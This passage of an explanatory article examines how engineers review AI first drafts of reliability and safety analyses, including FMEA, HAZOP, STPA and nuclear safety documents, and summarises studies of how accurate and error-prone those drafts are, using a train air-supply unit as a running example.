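# Human oversight of AI first passes in reliability, availability, maintainability and safety (RAMS) review

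## What RAMS review is and where AI now enters it

RAMS stands for reliability, availability, maintainability and safety, which engineers treat as a single discipline in railways, nuclear plant, process plant and similar systems. RAMS review means checking the documents a project uses to make its case on these four properties: hazard studies, tables of failures, reliability calculations, and the safety case that ties them together. Approval to put a system into service rests largely on these documents, because its safety must be judged before accidents could show it to be unsafe. In UK construction, RAMS also means "risk assessment and method statement", which is a site document and a different subject.

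The European railway standard for RAMS is EN 50126, published by CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards. Its first part, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2017), has one amendment, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2024). The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has since issued IEC 62278, which is derived from the European text. Part 1, IEC's *Railway applications* (2025), covers the general process, and Part 2, IEC's *Railway applications* (2025), covers the methods for safety. Both bodies prescribe a process and leave numerical targets, product certification and the approval procedure to others. Nuclear and process plants have their own standards but use the same kinds of document.

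Reliability is the ability of an item to work without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Maintainability is how easily people can keep it working or restore it after a failure. The IEC defines availability as the ability to be in a state to perform a required function at a given instant or over a given interval. It depends on reliability, maintainability and the support that maintenance staff get. A compressor that runs for an average of 2,000 hours between failures and takes 20 hours to restore is available for 2,000/2,020 of the time, or 99.0%. Halving the restoration time or doubling the time between failures would raise that to 99.5%. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm.

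### An example: the air supply unit of a train

An invented example is the compressed-air system of a passenger train. An electric motor drives a compressor, which fills a main reservoir that supplies air to the brakes, doors and suspension. A controller starts the compressor when the reservoir pressure falls to 8.5 bar and stops it at 10 bar. Two pressure switches back up the controller in case it fails to stop the motor. At 11 bar, each switch opens its own contactor (a heavy relay in the motor's power supply), so one working switch is enough to stop the compressor. Both switches sense the reservoir pressure through the same short pipe. The last barrier against overpressure is a spring-loaded safety valve on the reservoir.

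The four properties conflict even in a design this small. The second switch improves safety by making the compressor more likely to stop when it should, but it can also trip falsely and stop the compressor when nothing is wrong. The train then runs short of air, and on most trains the brakes come on and stay on, which reduces availability. IEC lists controlling such conflicts among the purposes of Part 1.

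### From concept to decommissioning

IEC divides the life of a system into twelve phases. In the first two, concept and system definition, the project team records what the air supply unit is, where its boundary runs and how the railway will use it. If the boundary stops at the reservoir outlet, the unit's analysis will leave out a leaking suspension bag that keeps the compressor running all day, and other analyses may miss it too.

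Phase 3 is risk analysis and evaluation. In this phase the project opens the hazard log, a running record of hazards, decisions, solutions and their implementation status. Railway News' *EN 50126 Project Compliance Checklist* lists the fields of an entry as identifier, description, cause, effect, severity, frequency, risk level and mitigation. "Reservoir pressure above design limit" would be an early entry for the unit. In phase 4 the project turns the entries into requirements, and in phase 5 it divides the requirements among the controller, the switches and the valve. Phase 6, design and implementation, includes the detailed failure analyses. The remaining phases cover, in order, manufacture, integration, validation, acceptance, operation with performance monitoring, and decommissioning.

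Engineers usually draw these phases as a V. Railway News' *Why EN 50126-1 Transforms European Rail Safety & Efficiency* describes the right arm as the stage where the project tests each level of the assembled system against the requirements at the same height on the left arm. If an early analysis leaves out a hazard, the project has no requirement for it and therefore no test.

The requirements may include a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four bands of required reliability for a safety function. SIL 1 covers tolerable rates of dangerous failure between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ an hour, each further level is ten times stricter, and SIL 4 reaches down to 10⁻⁹. Each SIL also requires a set of design and checking methods, because design mistakes can't be expressed as a rate per hour. CENELEC's *EN 50126-2:2017* (2017) does not allow SILs for non-electronic functions. On a plain reading, the safety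 valve therefore gets no SIL, and a document that assigns it SIL 2 is wrong, even though it looks thorough. The trip gets none either if the switches are simple diaphragms that move a contact.

### How the analyses work

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) produces a table with a row for each way in which each part can fail. A row for switch A might list the failure as contacts stuck closed, the cause as corrosion, and the effect as no trip from A, though B still protects. It would also list an annual test as the means of detection and give ratings for severity and likelihood. Because the analyst considers one failure at a time, FMEA tends to miss combinations of failures.

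A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a series of meetings in which a leader takes a team through a design section by section. The leader pairs guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and pressure. For "more pressure" at a reservoir, for example, the team looks for causes, consequences and safeguards. The result depends heavily on who takes part.

A fault tree starts from one unwanted event and traces it back through AND and OR gates to combinations of failures. For example, a reservoir overfills if the controller fails to stop the motor AND the trip fails. The trip fails if switches A AND B both fail, OR if the sensing pipe is blocked. The tree includes the blockage only if the analyst noticed the pipe. Such a blockage is a common-cause failure, a single cause that disables several parts assumed to fail independently.

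Analysts use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, to find unsafe control actions rather than broken parts. For each command, the analyst considers whether harm follows if it is missing, comes when it should not, comes too early, too late or out of order, or stops too soon or lasts too long. A start command that reaches the compressor while a technician has the pipework open is unsafe even though every part works, so an FMEA of the parts does not list it.

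Reliability calculations put numbers on all this. Suppose (the figures are as invented as the unit) that each switch with its contactor fails unnoticed at a rate $\lambda$ of 2 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, and that a technician tests both every $T$ = 8,760 hours, once a year. If the two fail independently, the average probability of finding both out of action is

$$\frac{(\lambda T)^2}{3} \approx 0.0001.$$

Now let a fraction $\beta$ = 10% of those failures come from the shared pipe and take out both switches together. The probability becomes

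$$\frac{((1-\beta)\lambda T)^2}{3} + \frac{\beta \lambda T}{2} \approx 0.00096.$$

The first answer was too optimistic by a factor of more than nine, although its arithmetic was correct. Both formulas also hold only while $\lambda T$ is small. An annex in Part 2 of the IEC standard lists common quantification mistakes, including mixing failure rates with probabilities and using formulas outside their range.

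The safety case is the structured argument, with evidence, that the unit is acceptably safe in a stated use. SIST's *Railway applications* (2012), a draft revision of EN 50126 that never became a standard, gives a layout familiar from railway signalling: a definition of the system, a quality management report, a safety management report, a technical safety report, references to related safety cases, and a conclusion. The FMEA and the fault tree serve as evidence for the technical safety report, so an error in either carries into the argument.

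### Who checks the work

IEC sets out separate specifications for the designer, verifier, validator, independent safety assessor and project manager, with different rules on their independence for phases 1 to 4 than for later phases.

For the air supply unit, the work is divided roughly as follows. The author, a designer or RAMS engineer, draws up the fault tree. The verifier checks it as an output of its phase, including whether it agrees with the drawings and the FMEA and whether the calculations are correct. The validator judges whether the finished unit meets its requirements and suits its intended use. The independent safety assessor, who is outside the project, judges whether the safety evidence is sufficient; the legal duties of this role vary by country and industry. The assessor can begin before the safety case is finished. In the process described by Railway News, for example, an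 independent safety assessor reviews the reasons behind each SIL. Finally, an authority gives or withholds approval, which IEC defines as permission to market or use a product for stated purposes or under stated conditions.

Many people read the fault tree, but they all start from the same document, so any branch the author left out is missing from every copy.

### Two kinds of AI first pass

AI systems, chiefly large language models, now make the first pass (the first complete attempt at an analysis or review) at some of this work, either by drafting or by screening. In drafting, the AI system writes the analysis. For example, an engineer supplies the drawings and parts list of the air supply unit and receives a filled-in FMEA, called an AI draft, to review. In screening, an engineer writes the FMEA and the AI system flags possible faults in it before the human reviewer starts, such as a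 part with no row or an effect that contradicts the hazard log.

Acmena, a rail safety assurance consultancy, tried both drafting and screening in a six-month trial in 2023, using open models on a private cloud. For drafting, its engineers supplied requirements, architecture and worked examples and had the models write arguments that a project had reduced risk "so far as reasonably practicable". They judged the drafts reasonably good. For screening, the models checked whether lower-level requirements really covered the high-level requirement above them. A requirements database such as IBM's DOORS can confirm that the requirements are linked, but a person would otherwise have to read them to judge coverage. Acmena estimated that the models were over 80% accurate at this task, though those models have long since been superseded.

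The models also clearly failed at what sounds like the trial's easiest task, listing the standards named in equipment datasheets. They often invented answers, and Acmena concluded that they made the team worse off. It blamed the loose structure of the datasheets. How easy a task is for a person is evidently a poor guide to whether an AI pass can help with it.

Research has since spread to neighbouring tasks. *Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI in Model-Based Engineering of Railway Systems* (Flammini, Nocente and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on railway verification and validation and names three possible uses: translating requirements from ordinary language into formal notation, converting models from one form to another, and generating tests. The concerns it raises include transparency and regulatory compliance.

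Using AI to draft an analysis changes the chain of review more than using it to screen one. IEC defines the entity that fills a role as a person, group or organisation, so under the standard the engineer is still the author of an AI-drafted FMEA, but in practice the engineer has become its first reviewer. Writing the table used to force someone to go through the unit part by part, which was itself a check, though no standard lists it as one. With screening, the engineer still goes through the unit this way, and the risk is that a later reader will assume that any passage the AI system did not flag is sound.

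### Reviewing paper and watching plant

Most research on supervising automation concerns cockpits and control rooms, where a machine acts and a person watches. Railways also use AI this way. *Enhancing Railways with Industry 4.0* (Vaiola, Boccellino et al., 2025) describes systems that monitor platforms, inspect track and warn early of failing equipment. An operator who misses something in these settings often finds out soon, because a train stops or a second alarm goes off. The operator may also have only seconds to act.

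A reviewer of documents, by contrast, has time to put the FMEA aside, fetch the piping drawing and phone the person who maintains the compressors, but no alarm sounds when a hazard is missing. The IEC distinguishes a failure, which is an event, from a fault, which is a state. An omission in an analysis is like a fault because it is present from the day the analysis is signed, with no event to reveal it.

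If the air supply unit's controller fails to stop the compressor once every ten years on each train, a fleet of 200 trains will need the trip 20 times a year. The calculation predicts that both switches will fail together about once in 50 years if it includes the blocked pipe, and once in nearly 500 years if it doesn't. Over a 30-year service life, the most likely number of such failures is zero in both cases, so the operating record would probably never expose the mistake of leaving out the blocked pipe. Annual tests might expose it if the technician applies the test pressure through the shared pipe. If the technician applies the pressure at the switches themselves, it bypasses the blockage and both switches pass.

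There is also no complete list of the true hazards of an air supply unit to check a draft against, whereas a biopsy can settle whether a radiologist was right about a shadow on a scan. The usual substitute is a list written by experts, which also has gaps. If an AI draft contains a hazard that the experts' list lacks, engineers can find out whether it is real only by doing further work. Comparing the two lists does not reveal hazards missing from both.

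## How accurate AI drafts of hazard and reliability analyses are

Papers on AI drafting of safety analyses have multiplied since 2023, but many do not measure accuracy. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 papers on large language models in safety engineering, including 29 on FMEA and ten each on STPA and fault trees. Of the 90, 26 discuss ideas without a full implementation and 38 rely mainly on careful prompting. Vendors have since replaced most of the models researchers tested, so an accuracy figure is of little use without its date, model and scoring method.

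### What an accuracy figure measures

Most studies compare the AI draft with a reference analysis written by experts. Precision is the share of the draft's items that also appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's items that appear in the draft. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the air supply unit has 25 real hazards and an expert's worksheet lists 20 of them. An AI draft contains 23 items, of which 18 match the worksheet. Its recall is 18/20, its precision is 18/23 and its F1 is 0.84, whether or not the other five items are real hazards. If those five are the hazards that the expert missed, the draft covers 23 of the 25 and contains no mistakes, but if the model invented them, it covers only 18.

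A score against one expert's worksheet therefore measures agreement with that expert, not completeness, and it would change if another expert had written the worksheet. Some researchers instead ask experts to judge each item in the draft. This method identifies false items, but it identifies missing ones only if the judges also do the analysis.

Gangopadhyay and colleagues warn that the published answers to public case studies may be in a model's training data, so a good score may partly reflect memorization. They recommend testing models on unpublished or newly built cases with expert reference analyses.

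### HAZOP

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of AI-drafted HAZOP in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same prompt and the same piping and instrumentation diagram, a drawing of a plant's pipes, vessels, valves and instruments. The models filled in worksheets dozens of pages long. All four had F1 scores above 86% for similarity to an expert's worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were semantically valid.

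A likely explanation for the gap is that similar wording can have opposite meanings. "High pressure because the outlet valve is closed" and "high pressure because the outlet valve is open" differ by one word, and only the first makes sense for most vessels. HAZOP worksheets on the same diagram also use the same guide words and equipment names, so a poor worksheet looks much like a good one.

Gemini produced the most scenarios, an average of 34.3 per worksheet. At the study's validity rates, a worksheet of that length would contain 6 to 13 valid scenarios. The models also heavily favoured procedural safeguards, such as instructions to operators, and offered little variety in other measures. The study appeared in February 2026, but GPT-4o dates from 2024. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) credits the study to S. Qi and colleagues in its reference list.

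AI drafts are cheap and quick to produce. Lee and colleagues put the cheapest model, Llama, at about one US cent per worksheet. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes a workflow that produces about 200 rows in 20 minutes. The paper gives no accuracy figure because industrial reference worksheets are scarce, and relies instead on comparisons between workflows and on expert opinion. If a reviewer needs three minutes to check each row, reviewing 200 rows would take ten hours.

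### FMEA

The figures for FMEA are higher, but they mostly concern finding and copying information. Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, had general-purpose models read architecture diagrams of several automotive systems and fill in complete FMEA sheets. The models were 92% accurate at extracting signals and categorising components, measured against a reference validated by people with over 12 years of functional safety experience. Their ratings for severity, occurrence and detectability were 70% to 90% accurate.

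If that range applies to each rating separately and the errors are independent, all three ratings are right in 34% to 73% of rows. Where a project multiplies the three to rank its failures, one wrong rating can change a row's rank. Neither percentage measures how many real failure modes the draft contained. Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy also found that poor diagrams markedly reduced accuracy and that the models could not reliably devise new detection measures.

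*A Retrieval-Augmented Generation System for Automated Functional Safety Analysis* (Hammad, Moro and Taher, 2026) reports a perfect score on a narrower task. The tool drafts FMEA, fault tree and dependent-failure tables for AUTOSAR, a standard software platform for vehicles. Before drafting, it retrieves the specifications of the relevant modules and checks that the documents describe a connection between those modules. On 15 selected modules, it found all 95 documented dependencies and reported no false ones.

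The perfect score covers only those dependencies, not the rows of the analysis. Three functional safety engineers judged the tables useful as starting points, which is a weaker test. Because the check accepts only documented connections, the tool will tend to leave out undocumented ones, and the score can't detect these omissions. For example, the tool could miss the pipe shared by the two pressure switches in the air supply unit unless someone had documented that both switches depend on it.

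Hammad and colleagues also report an older result by Hassani and colleagues, who used a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to draft FMEA content from customers' reviews of cars. The model extracted failure modes with 84% accuracy, and 85.5% of the effects it gave were relevant. Customers describe failures that have already happened, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the model would predict failures from a new design.

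Models can also convert an existing FMEA into another form. In *ACE*, a paper presented in 2026, Venkatesh, Oudmans and Zurfluh used small open models to turn FMEA material into bowtie diagrams, which place one critical event between its causes and its consequences and show the barriers on each side. The sources were tables and text from a US Navy reliability handbook, and one expert drew the reference diagrams for a sensor, a valve assembly and a shaft. On tables, with strict instructions about format, the models often had F1 scores above 0.8. All of them struggled with narrative text, inventing entries, listing causes as effects and departing from the reference diagrams. The reference diagrams sometimes included causes that the source never stated, which made it hard to tell a model's invention from a reasonable inference.

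*How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* (Collier and colleagues, *Risk Analysis*, 2025) covers a related task.

### STPA

*Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), a presentation from an MIT workshop, shows how an AI draft can be labelled STPA without following the method. A user uploaded the STPA Handbook and asked ChatGPT for losses and hazards for a telecommunications satellite. In STPA, a hazard statement names the system, an unsafe condition of that system and the losses the condition can lead to. ChatGPT listed items such as a malfunction of the thermal control system, which is a component failure of the kind found in an FMEA. According to the presentation, none of its hazards complied with the handbook.

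AI drafts have been somewhat more accurate on the later steps of STPA. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025), Diemert and Weber found fewer than half of a model's outputs correct in 2023, and Charalampidou, Dokas and colleagues found about half correct with ChatGPT-4. (The paper appears to cite the second study by its lead author's first name.) Charalampidou's team gave the model one control action at a time, so it never received the whole system as input.

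A low success rate creates a lot of review work in STPA because the number of entries multiplies at each step. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a system with 20 control actions can yield 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. If half the unsafe control actions are wrong, a reviewer has to find and correct 40 of them before the scenarios are worth reading.

Their own tool gives GPT-4o an image of the control structure with the losses and hazards, and asks for 50 items at once. They report a high degree of accuracy, judging the items by counting how many an engineer accepts as valid for the system. This count doesn't include valid items that GPT-4o missed. Their test case comes from the STPA Handbook, a public document that may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

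Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, compared ChatGPT and Gemini on STPA and the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which examines how ordinary variation in different activities can combine to cause an accident. ChatGPT gave fuller answers and followed the requested format more closely. Neither model used systems thinking when it worked alone, and neither followed up on its earlier outputs, even though each step of STPA builds on the one before. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT for STPA of automatic emergency braking and a system for managing electricity demand, and concluded that it may be inadequate without human intervention.

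Querying a model repeatedly makes its answers more complete, but only up to a limit. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) asked models to list every sensor or actuator in a specification, then combined each component with all its possible unsafe actions. Repeated queries raised recall quickly until it levelled off at around 92% for every model, while precision kept falling. In a system with 25 sensors and actuators, 92% recall misses two of them and every unsafe action that involves them.

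### Fault trees and human reliability

There is much less evidence on fault trees. *JFTA-Bench* (2026) contains 126 trees averaging 140 nodes each, but its models use existing trees to locate faults in conversation with a simulated user. *JFTA-Bench* attributes most failures to weak planning. Hammad's tool does draft fault tree tables, but its perfect score is for the dependencies behind them. Neither result shows whether a model would choose the right gates for the air supply unit or add the branch for the blocked pipe.

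Human reliability analysis estimates how likely people are to fail at safety-critical tasks. Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025), in *From Checklists to Chatbots*, had Claude Opus 4.1 write two scenarios in which a steam generator tube ruptures at a nuclear plant, one simple and one with several complications. They supplied no plant data. The same model then analysed both scenarios with IDHEAS-ECA, a method developed by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and two experts in the method reviewed the result.

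The scenarios were coherent, with realistic procedures and instrument readings, although some pressure settings may have come from different plant designs. The analysis was much weaker. The model listed six human failures without the narrative, timeline and task analysis that should come first. It used terms from other methods and called some failure modes "dominant" before anyone had calculated a probability. It also split cooling and depressurising the reactor into two failures, which analysts commonly treat as one because each action affects the other. Treating the two as independent in a calculation would repeat the mistake made with the two pressure switches.

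Hildebrandt and Arigi tested one model on one type of accident and gave no numerical score. They concluded that such an analysis would be unsuitable for safety-critical use. *KRAIL* (2024) proposes combining a language model with IDHEAS data to estimate the basic error probabilities, the step that Claude's analysis did not reach.

### Risk ratings with models of 2026

The largest test, which also used the most recent models, concerns cars. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 cases from industrial hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), the early study in which car makers identify hazardous events and rate their risk. It tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1,000 of the cases. Every case involves the same malfunction, unintended drive force, but the road, weather, traffic and speed vary.

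Each model first described the hazardous event, the hazard and the people at risk. It then rated severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how well the people involved can avoid harm). A fixed lookup table turns these three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. A rating of QM, below A, means ordinary quality management is enough.

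GPT-5.5 had the best F1 for the ASIL, 0.261, averaged over the levels so that rare ones counted as much as common ones. It got 41.5% of the levels right. Wu and colleagues also wrote a simple program that rates each case from a few facts. For example, it gives the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved. The program's F1 for the ASIL was 0.171, which beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. On controllability, it beat 13 of the 18.

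Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made the most dangerous error more common. Across all nine models, the share of ASIL A, B and C cases wrongly rated QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. Yet most of the models assigned the correct level more often. QM is a common answer in the data, so a model can gain accuracy by choosing it more often, even as it dismisses more real risks. A project that compares tools only on overall accuracy could therefore pick the less safe one.

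Wu and colleagues describe the models as much better at hazard analysis than at rating risk. That holds for identifying the people at risk, where 16 of the 18 combinations scored above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the best score for the chain of causes behind the hazardous event was 0.200. The experts' reference answers may partly explain this low score. In a worked example, the expert's answer places the car on a downhill road and the model's answer places it on a straight one, but the printed scenario mentions no slope. Another AI model did the scoring, and its marks agreed closely with those of certified engineers on a sample of 180 outputs. That agreement supports the marking but doesn't show that the experts' answers were complete.

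Two engineers reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of the annotations before a senior engineer settled the differences. Both were checking existing analyses, which probably made them agree more than if they had rated the cases from scratch. Even so, the gap between the models and the experts is wide.

### The errors and which of them a reader can see

Errors in AI drafts fall into five groups: missing items, false items, generic items, wrong numbers and inconsistent repeats. An AI-drafted FMEA and fault tree for the air supply unit could contain all five.

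The draft might leave out the blocked sensing pipe, and nothing in the draft would show that it was missing. Some omissions are easier to catch. The two experts on human reliability noticed that the timeline was missing because their method requires one, and reviewers can find a part that has no row by comparing the draft with the parts list. They have no similar list for finding missing interactions between parts.

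A false item might be a low-oil switch that the compressor doesn't have. Someone who knows the unit will spot it, but anyone else has to check the drawing, because the item looks as plausible as the rows around it. Hammad and colleagues describe a common source of such errors in software: a model confuses modules with similar names unless there are strict limits on which documents it uses.

Generic entries are easy to spot. For example, "Compressor malfunction affects system performance; carry out regular maintenance" would fit any compressor. Gangopadhyay and colleagues list generic entries, duplicate entries and missed rare hazards among the recurring problems in the papers they reviewed. A draft can contain generic entries and also miss hazards, and a long table of generic rows makes a missing hazard harder to notice.

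Only some wrong numbers are easy to spot. A reader can see that a spring-loaded safety valve should not have a SIL, and can check an ASIL against the lookup table. The judgement behind a rating is harder to check. In one of Wu's cases, a person crosses the road 33 m ahead of a car that is already slowing from 40 km/h. The model gave controllability the worst rating where the experts gave it a mild one, which raised the ASIL from B to D. The model's row looks right because it is consistent with the lookup table. To catch the error, a reviewer would have to work out that the car needs about three seconds to cover the 33 m even at a steady 40 km/h.

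The last kind, inconsistent repeats, can't be seen in a single draft. If one run lists the blocked pipe and the next does not, a reader who has only the second won't know it was left out. Liang and Sin name reproducibility as a challenge for AI-drafted HAZOP, but Venkatesh and colleagues got identical outputs from ten runs with different random seeds, using small models on their own computers with the other settings fixed. Identical runs also repeat the same mistakes, so consistency isn't evidence of accuracy.

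### What carries over to a new project

These percentages can't be applied to current models. The studies used different tasks and scoring, so we can't tell from them how much newer models have improved at drafting a HAZOP or an STPA. Lee and colleagues' figure of 19% to 37% for valid scenarios may be far too low for a late-2026 model, or may still be roughly right for a difficult diagram.

The industry also matters, and none of these tests covered a railway system. The weakest ratings in Wu's study were for controllability, which the railway hazard log described earlier does not record, so that result can't predict how well a model would rate frequency and severity for the air supply unit.

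The kinds of error are a safer guide than the error rates, because missing context, generic entries and unsupported ratings appear with several methods and with models from different years. Some limits also come from the input rather than the model. If no document specifies where the technician applies the test pressure, even a better model can only generate a question about it or a guess.

| Task | Main result | Strength of the evidence |
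|---|---|---|
| Rating automotive risk | Best F1 for the ASIL 0.261 (Wu and colleagues, nine models of 2026) | Strong for one malfunction; the ratings are unreliable |
| Extracting parts, signals and documented dependencies | 92% accuracy (Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy, 2026); all 95 dependencies found (Hammad and colleagues, 2026) | Moderate; selected or clearly structured sources |
| Turning FMEA tables into bowties | F1 often above 0.8 (Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026, small open models) | Moderate to weak; three components, and poor results on narrative text |
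| Drafting HAZOP scenarios | 19% to 37% valid (Lee and colleagues, 2026, with GPT-4o and others) | Weak; one diagram and older models |
| Rating FMEA rows | 70% to 90% accuracy (Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy, 2026) | Weak; several automotive diagrams |
| Drafting unsafe control actions in STPA | About half correct or fewer in studies from 2023 onwards, as Raeisdanaei and colleagues report | Weak; older models |
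| Human reliability analysis | Required steps missing and methods mixed (Hildebrandt and Arigi, 2025, Claude Opus 4.1) | Weak; one accident type and no score |
| Drafting the logic of a fault tree | No accuracy figure in these studies | None |
| Finding all the real hazards of a system | No study here measures it | None |

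## AI drafts of safety cases and licensing documents

A safety case or licensing document draws mostly on analyses that engineers have already done, so an AI system has more to look up and less to discover when drafting one than when drafting a HAZOP. It still has to pick the right facts out of many documents, keep them consistent and explain why they show that the plant is acceptably safe.

Some of the fullest accounts of such drafting come from US nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, spent over 250,000 staff hours and evaluated about two million pages for a single application from the reactor company NuScale. Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues (2025) give these figures in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, their plan for a trial at Idaho National Laboratory. The Department of Energy (DOE) authorises some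 test reactors itself, based on a documented safety analysis that describes the facility, analyses its hazards and possible accidents, and sets out how the operator will manage safety.

### The trial at Idaho National Laboratory

Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) published the results under the same main title as the plan. They used a pre-release Microsoft tool, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, to draft one chapter of a preliminary documented safety analysis for a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor in DOME, a real test bed for reactors producing up to 20 megawatts of heat. The chapter describes the plant and site and summarises the safety case. The trial did not cover the chapters that analyse hazards and accidents.

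The team began by asking nuclear safety analysts and design engineers which documents each section should draw on. The sources included system descriptions, engineering calculations, a hazard evaluation and an FMEA. The team took the outline from an industry template and wrote a prompt for each section.

The tool then split the documents into passages of about 1,200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each section, it retrieved the passages whose vectors best matched the request and gave them to GPT-4o to write from. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

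The team also connected the tool to DeepLynx Nexus, the laboratory's central store of project data, which held the design requirements for DOME and the reactor. The tool queried it with the user's own login and was instructed to search there before reporting that information was missing. A draft written with such a link can use the current value of a design parameter instead of one from an old copy of a report.

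Several GPT-4o agents, each with different instructions, shared the writing. An orchestrator assigned the work, a research agent gathered evidence, a content agent wrote each section in several passes, and a review agent commented on the result. Because the writer and the reviewer were the same model, the reviewer was likely to miss some of what the writer missed.

Next, the team changed the retrieval settings one at a time and redrafted a section on the plant's major structures. With passages of 300 tokens, the draft covered the reactor building in depth and neglected the other structures. With 2,400, it repeated the reactor building section almost word for word. When the tool accepted passages with a relevance score as low as 20%, the draft included plausible features, such as a secondary control centre, that had no clear basis in the sources. At 100%, it left out real details, including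 the wind and snow loads, and a reviewer of the finished chapter could not tell that a threshold had removed them. But the team repeated the drafting for only one of the five settings, and GPT-4o's output varies from run to run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Finally, the team gave the same prompt to two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and scored the three drafts from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Microsoft's tool averaged 2.5, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.3 and Claude averaged 5. The design limits containment leakage to 5,500 cubic centimetres a second at 10 psi. Both newer models gave this figure, but Microsoft's tool gave 10,500, which appears in none of the sources. GPT-5.2 left out the reactor protection system.

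Even the perfect score needs checking. Sinha Roy and colleagues quote Claude's description of the reactor protection system as an example of good technical detail. The description says the system acts when two out of four channels agree, but it lists only three channels, A, B and C. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a fourth channel housed elsewhere, but a reviewer should still ask about the discrepancy because the number of channels determines how many failures the system can tolerate. The comparison also covered only one section, and it changed the model and the surrounding software together, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the model.

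### What the experts found wrong

Nuclear safety analysts reviewed the whole chapter from the Microsoft tool. The most serious errors were details from other kinds of reactor. The draft described an emergency core cooling system and control by boric acid, neither of which is part of the design. It also gave a power of 600 megawatts, 30 times the maximum DOME can host. One analyst complained that the chapter lacked numerical design parameters and left the safety classification of equipment and the boundaries between systems unclear. When boundaries are unclear, the analyses of two neighboring systems can both omit the same hazard.

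The analysts also found that sections were wordy, repeated one another and repeatedly defined the same acronyms. Some contained leftover instructions, first-person remarks or fragments of conversation between the agents. These faults are easy to see but tedious to remove, and they distract reviewers from errors like the 600-megawatt figure.

Sinha Roy and colleagues blame GPT-4o for much of this, but they also list causes unrelated to the model. The document indexer could read only text, so it lost the tables and figures that held many of the parameters. A limit on the agents' exchanges cut some off midway, and the document-wide consistency check did not work. Some values, such as the reactor's shutdown margin, were not final in any source. The researchers also blame prompts written without expert input, although they write elsewhere that experts had told the team what content they expected.

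The experts estimated that starting from the draft could save about 50% of the time it takes to write the analysis by hand. Nobody timed either way of working, and the estimate covers the whole analysis, although the experts had seen only a descriptive chapter. The report's summary correctly describes the saving as expected, but a later passage describes it as demonstrated.

Sinha Roy and colleagues had planned a stricter test. Experts who had not helped write DOME's approved safety analysis would compare the AI draft with that analysis, using a checklist that included time to completion. DOE staff would then conduct a mock regulatory review. The team instead used a newer template, which ruled out a direct comparison with the approved document, and it reports neither checklist scores nor a mock review.

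### Everstar's 208 pages in a day

The second trial used Gordian, an AI tool from the company Everstar. The US Department of Energy (2026) reports that Gordian converted the preliminary safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into the form of an NRC licence application. It produced 208 pages in one day, a job that normally takes a team four to six weeks. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) adds that the output was only chapter 5, and that experts had written both the source documents and the detailed instructions for each step. Gordian therefore reorganised existing analysis to fit another regulator's format, which is useful but much easier to automate than analysing a new design.

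The one day covers only generation. An expert checked the output afterwards, but neither account gives the hours spent on checking or on writing the instructions. If an expert can check 20 pages a day against the sources, the 208 pages take just over ten working days, and generation and checking together take a little over two weeks. At eight pages a day, checking alone takes 26 working days, or more than five weeks, which removes most of the saving in calendar time. A chapter written by people also needs checking, so a fair comparison would count the person-hours of writing and checking for both methods.

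The expert told DOE that the result was what one would expect of a "Revision 0 document", meaning a first issue. According to Nuclear News, the tool sometimes confused a parameter's safety limit with its operating range. For the air supply unit, the operating range is 8.5 to 10 bar and the safety limit is the design pressure of the reservoir. A document that mixed them up could give the design pressure as a normal working pressure. Both numbers would be real and sourced, so a check for invented figures would not find the mistake.

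DOE also praises the tool for comprehensively identifying missing information. Confirming that would require an independent list of what was missing, and DOE does not mention one.

### Citation guardrails in the Idaho State University pilot

Mandelli, Wang and O'Rear, in *From Data to Evidence*, describe a system designed to address the risk of unsupported claims. They used it to draft a safety analysis report for Idaho State University's AGN-201M, a small research reactor. Before drafting a section, the system checks whether the passages it has retrieved cover each topic that NRC guidance requires, and warns the analyst about topics with no evidence.

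Four guardrails then apply to the text. The model must cite a passage for every factual claim, and where it has no evidence for a required topic, it must insert a marker that the information is not available. After that, a program compares each sentence with the evidence. If the sentence has the vector $s$ and the passages have the vectors $e_i$, the program flags the sentence when

$$\max_i \frac{s \cdot e_i}{\lVert s \rVert \, \lVert e_i \rVert} < 0.30,$$

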